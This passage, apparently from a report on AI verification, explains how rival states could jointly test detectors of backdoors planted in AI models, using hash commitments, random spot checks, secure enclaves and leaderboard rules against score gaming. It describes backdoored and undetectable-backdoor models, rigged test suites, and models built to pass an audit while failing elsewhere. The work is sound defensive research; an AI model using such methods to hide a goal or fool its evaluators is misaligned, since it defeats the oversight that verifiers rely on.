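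A later experiment shows that a detector can score perfectly on a hidden test and still fail on similar backdoors that the test excluded. For a 2024 round on language models, the testers accepted a backdoored model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95 percent of the time. The best detectors from four teams separated backdoored from clean models perfectly on the 12 hidden test models. The testers then ran these detectors on backdoored models they had left out because the triggers worked less reliably. In the worst case, a detector did no better than guessing. This result rests on very few models, and a similar experiment with question-answering models found only a slight drop for most detectors.

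Secrecy also did not stop teams from tailoring their tools to the scoring formula, which they knew. The first formula heavily penalized confident mistakes, so teams learned to avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1. The programme eventually switched to a measure of how well a detector ranked backdoored models above clean ones.

Only 194 of TrojAI's 19,264 models were large language models, and the rounds that used them had no separate holdout set. TrojAI's evidence that keeping models hidden limits tuning therefore comes from simpler networks than the ones two states would want to inspect.

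### Who keeps the secret

If each state keeps its own secret models, as Harack and colleagues recommended for evaluations in general, state A can test state B's tool on models that the tool's developers have never seen. But B would have no way to check a bad score. A's secret models would also be useless for scoring A's own tool, because that tool's developers might have had access to them.

A neutral custodian could hold the models and keep them secret from both states, but its staff would become targets for spies and recruiters. The states could instead encrypt the models and split the key into two numbers that add up to it, with each state holding one. If the split were random, neither state could learn anything about the key from its own number. Neither could open the models without the other, though either could block a test by withholding its number. They would need to agree beforehand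 that a state that did so would forfeit the round.

If state B built a model, B's engineers know its goal and may have kept a copy, no matter who holds the key. A joint lock therefore keeps the models secret from both states' tool developers only if an outside designer built them, or if a joint team did and nobody on it shared the details. If each state builds its own share, each model is secret only from the other state, which is another reason to count a tool's results only on models the rival built.

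### A sealed exchange, step by step

Two states that each build their own models could organise a test as follows. No states are known to have tried this, and the numbers are examples.

1. Each state builds 40 models, some of them clean, and writes a record of what it planted in each.
2. Each state publishes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of every model's weights and of every record. It also publishes a hash of its finished inspection tool.
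3. The states draw 10 of each side's models at random. The builder hands them over with their records, and the rival's engineers look for signs of rigging.
4. Each tool examines the rival's other 30 models on computers that both states control. The computers store the tool's reports.
5. The builders publish the records for those 30 models. Both states check the records against the hashes and work out the scores.

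The two states could combine two secret numbers, as in joint training, so that neither can steer the draw. Each would choose a number from 1 to 40, publish a hash of it, and reveal the number only after the other's hash was public. If A chose 17 and B chose 31, the sum would be 48, and subtracting 40 would select model 8. The state that reveals its number last could work out the result before revealing it and refuse to continue, so the rules should treat a refusal as a failed check.

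A must also publish the hash of its tool before its engineers see the 10 opened models, or they could adjust the tool to B's methods just before the scoring. B must publish the hashes of its models before the draw, or it could replace the chosen ones with honest versions.

### What a hash proves

A hash is a short string that a public formula computes from a file. SHA-256, a common formula, produces a 256-bit hash from a file of any size, and changing a single weight in a model changes the hash completely. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. If B later reveals a record that matches the published hash, A knows that B wrote it before the test. B therefore cannot claim after a correct detection that the goal was something else, or make a false alarm look correct by relabelling a clean model.

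A hash used this way is a form of cryptographic commitment. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), a commitment must reveal nothing about its contents and make it impossible to substitute different contents later. A plain hash of a short record can reveal what the record says. If B hashed the words "favours Russia", A could hash thousands of likely phrases and look for a match. A could also hash public models to recognise a clean model that was an exact copy of one. To prevent this, B should add a long random number to each file before hashing it and reveal the number along with the file.

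The hash does not show that the record is true, because B can hash a false record, or a model with a second goal that the record leaves out. A random draw would not help either if B had filled the whole pool with models that a copy of tool A had failed on.

Hashes of the weights also don't show how B trained a model. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a running record in which the trainer commits to the model's weights and data during training and verifiers occasionally challenge a step. Such a record could show that B followed its declared recipe, but the recipe might still have taught the model something nobody intended or noticed.

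The hash of a tool has similar limits. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) studied methods that let a company prove to an auditor that its model meets a standard without revealing the model. A commitment prevents the company from switching models after the audit. But if the company knows the test data before it commits, it can construct training data that produces a model that passes the audit but can do little else. One of their models was over 99 percent accurate on the audit data and less than 30 percent accurate on fresh examples of the same kind. They judged six of nine recently published methods at least partly vulnerable to such attacks.

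A's developers could do the same with an inspection tool if they saw the secret models before they committed to it. The hash would then prove only that A had used one tool throughout. Luck and colleagues' remedy is to use test data independent of both the audited model and its training data. They also warn against reusing test data once the model's owner has learned much of it.

### Opening some models at random

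The 10 opened models are a spot check on the builder. Say B has rigged 8 of its 40 models, for example by sealing false records. The chance that none of the 8 is among the 10 opened is

(32/40) × (31/39) × … × (23/31) ≈ 0.076,

or about 7.6 percent. The table gives this chance for other numbers of rigged and opened models.

| Models opened, out of 40 | 2 rigged | 4 rigged | 8 rigged |
|---|---|---|---|
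| 5 | 76% | 57% | 31% |
| 10 | 56% | 30% | 7.6% |
| 20 | 24% | 5% | 0.2% |

Spot checks are good at catching heavy rigging and poor at catching light rigging, which can be enough. In the earlier cross-test, tool A found 35 percent of the goals in B's honest models, just above the one-third needed to deter cheating. If B slipped 2 unsolvable models past the check, they would be among the 30 used for scoring, and tool A's expected score would fall to

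0.35 × 28/30 ≈ 33 percent,

slightly below the threshold. With 8 unsolvable models the score would fall to about 26 percent, but B would probably be caught.

These chances hold only if A's engineers recognise a rigged model once they open it. If they would recognise only half of B's rigged models, the chance that A misses all 8 rises from 7.6 to about 33 percent. A can expose a false record fairly easily by asking B to demonstrate the goal, but a private mark is harder to spot. If B has used an undetectable backdoor to give a clean model a second goal, A could open all 40 models without finding it.

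Accidental errors complicate the check further, because a builder can plant a goal too weakly without meaning to, as happened with some AuditBench models. To allow for this, the states might decide to overlook one faulty model in the sample, but that would raise a builder's chance of getting through with 8 rigged models to about 34 percent. They could avoid making this allowance by requiring builders to test every planted goal before sealing, so that nobody could excuse a false record as an accident.

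Opened models can no longer be used in the secret test, because A's engineers have seen the weights and the answers, but they can join the known suite for practice. Opening more models makes the spot check more thorough but leaves fewer for scoring, which makes the score less precise. If the states open 10 of the 40 models, a tool with a detection rate of about 50 percent is scored on the remaining 30, with a 95 percent margin of error of 18 points either way. If they open 20, the margin is 22 points.

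### What repeated scores give away

Developers would like to test more than one version of a tool, but they learn something about the secret models from every score. An attacker could learn a lot this way. For example, a tool could ignore hidden goals entirely, recognise each model by its hash, and report "clean" or "not clean" at random, always giving the same answer for the same model. On 100 secret models, half of them clean, it would be right about 50 times, but by luck some versions would be right 45 times and others 55.

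After submitting 100 such versions, the attacker could reverse the answers of every version that had scored below 50, then combine all 100 by majority vote. The combined tool would be right about 79 percent of the time on these models without inspecting any of them. At TrojAI's rate of one submission every 12 hours, the attack would take 50 days. The testers could make it harder by slightly altering the weights before each run, which would change the hashes, but the tool might recognise a model in some other way.

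*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a scoring rule for this problem in machine-learning competitions. If a participant's new score beats their best released score by a set margin, the rule releases the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of that margin. Otherwise, it repeats the best released score. With a margin of 5 points, a developer whose three versions scored 50, 53 and 57 percent would see 50, 50 and 55. This would hide most of the small differences that the attack depends on.

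Blum and Hardt prove that the best score on display stays close to the tool's true performance, even if the participant uses every earlier answer to design the next submission. With *k* submissions and *n* test examples, the worst error is at most proportional to

(log *k* / *n*)^(1/3).

The number of submissions, *k*, hardly matters, since going from 100 to 10,000 only doubles log *k*. The number of test examples matters much more, because halving the error takes eight times as many. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, improved on this with a randomised version that needs five to six times as many.

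Blum and Hardt compared the Ladder with the method of Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions. Kaggle limited how often people could submit and how precise the scores were, and used a second hidden set for the final ranking. Under a deliberate attack, Kaggle's public scores quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder's were only slightly off. On real entries from a Kaggle competition, the two methods gave almost the same ranking because there had been little overfitting. Repeated scoring may do little harm when developers want a good tool, but a state could have reasons to attack the test.

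The Ladder also assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. If A entered tools through ten nominally separate laboratories, the suite would need ten times as many secret models to give the same protection. A limit of one account per state would be easier to enforce than a limit of one per laboratory.

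### The reusable holdout

The Ladder protects only a participant's best score. A developer may also want to know whether each new version works as well on secret models as on known ones. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that answers this kind of question many times while revealing little about the secret data.

The Thresholdout algorithm compares the result on the known data with the result on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the known result, so the developer learns only that they are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout result with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It also adds noise to the threshold so that a developer cannot work out its exact value. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering. If a version of tool A scored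 70 percent on the known suite and 68 percent on the secret models, the algorithm would return 70. If it scored 70 and 50 percent, the algorithm might return 52, and the developer would have used up one of a limited number of chances to detect overfitting.

To show why this is needed, Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no classifier could truly be right more than 50 percent of the time. They followed the common procedure of picking the features that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combining the best 500. The resulting classifier scored above 63 percent on the same holdout. Thresholdout eliminated this false gain in accuracy, and when they made 20 features informative, the procedure still found a good classifier.

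The number of questions the method can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that the number of overfitted results grows no faster than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative for a wider range of hypotheses, counts this as a limitation. For test models, a more serious drawback is the number of examples the guarantee requires. If the states wanted 100 answers that were all within 10 points of the truth, with 95 percent confidence and a budget of ten overfitted results, the theorem's formula would require about 14 million secret models. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those settings for direct use and chose much looser ones for their experiment. Even so, their experiment had 10,000 holdout examples, while a joint suite might have 30 secret models.

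The mathematics therefore gives the states good rules but no useful guarantee with only a few dozen models. They could withhold small differences in scores, as the Ladder does, and set a fixed budget, as the reusable holdout does. With so few models, it would be safer still to release one score per tool and then build a new set.

### Scoring without showing the tool or the model

In the sealed exchange, A doesn't want B to study its inspection tool, and B doesn't want A to copy its secret models. Each could give its files to computers that run the tool on the models and release only the result. Harack (2026) adds in *AI Verification* that the test material may be dangerous, since a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons can contain such knowledge.

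One way to do this is to use a secure enclave, a part of a chip meant to hide its contents even from the machine's owner. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes an enclave that signs a statement of which model ran. The enclave also fixes a hash of each party's private input before the computation starts, and ties the output to that model, those inputs and a fixed set of instructions. Each signature includes a fresh number from the party checking it, so nobody can pass off an old result as new. This would let B confirm that A had run the tool A had committed to, and let A confirm that the tool had examined the model B had sealed.

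Harack reports that the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a similar exchange. All parties could inspect the code, which then ran on private data from more than one organisation. He thinks the existing technology is probably good enough for commercial models but may not withstand a determined attack by a state such as the United States or China. For greater security, he suggests combining cryptographic commitments with a neutral data centre that both states oversee. Baker and colleagues' list of infrastructure still to be built includes small computer clusters that both sides can physically secure. They warn that relying on the chips' own security features would also mean trusting the chips' suppliers.

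A test suite would be an easier first use for such a centre than the inspection of deployed models. It would need little computing power, and a test model built from a public base model with an artificial goal contains few state secrets. A security breach would expose only test models, whereas a leak from a real inspection could expose a military system. The inspection tool might be more sensitive than the test models, particularly if it used an unreleased AI model as its investigator. AuditBench's investigator was a commercial model that Anthropic runs on outside servers. In a centre with no outside connection, A would have to bring its investigator's weights inside.

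Private computation would not help if the tool's report could reveal secrets. TrojAI's testers returned relevant logs to the team that had submitted a detector, which was reasonable among researchers on the same side, but a rival could write a tool that hid details of the test models in its logs or in the wording of its findings. The states could keep the full report inside the centre, have an agreed AI judge compare it with the builder's record there, and release only the number of correct answers. Developers would then get no explanation when a tool failed, so they would need a separate trial system with public models, as TrojAI's teams had.

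### Detecting leaks and replacing used models

If tool A scores much higher on secret models that have been in storage for a year than on new ones made by the same recipe, someone may have leaked the old ones. The gap could also be due to chance or to tuning A to earlier scores. Decoys would give clearer evidence of a leak. The custodian could give each staff member a slightly different list of planted goals, each with one false entry. If A reported a false goal that appeared on only one person's list, that list would probably have leaked. The real records would remain sealed under their hashes, so the decoys would not affect the scoring.

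Even without a leak, the states would have to replace the models regularly. Once the builders publish the records for the 30 scored models, tool developers know which goals were in the set. If the weights stay sealed, the models could in theory be reused, but a developer could add those goals to the tool's list of guesses. Retiring all 40 models after each round would be safer, but two rounds a year would then require 160 models from the two states together. TrojAI's testers had 28,235 unreleased models that had missed the accuracy requirements or were surplus. Most were small networks, though, and each new language model would need a goal that the builder had checked.

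New models also make rounds hard to compare. If tool A's score rises from 40 to 50 percent, the tool may have improved or the new models may be easier. To help tell which, the states could run an unchanged older version of each tool in every round. If the old version of tool A stayed at 40 percent while the new one reached 50, the improvement would be more believable. With 30 models in each round, though, a difference of 10 points could still be due to chance.
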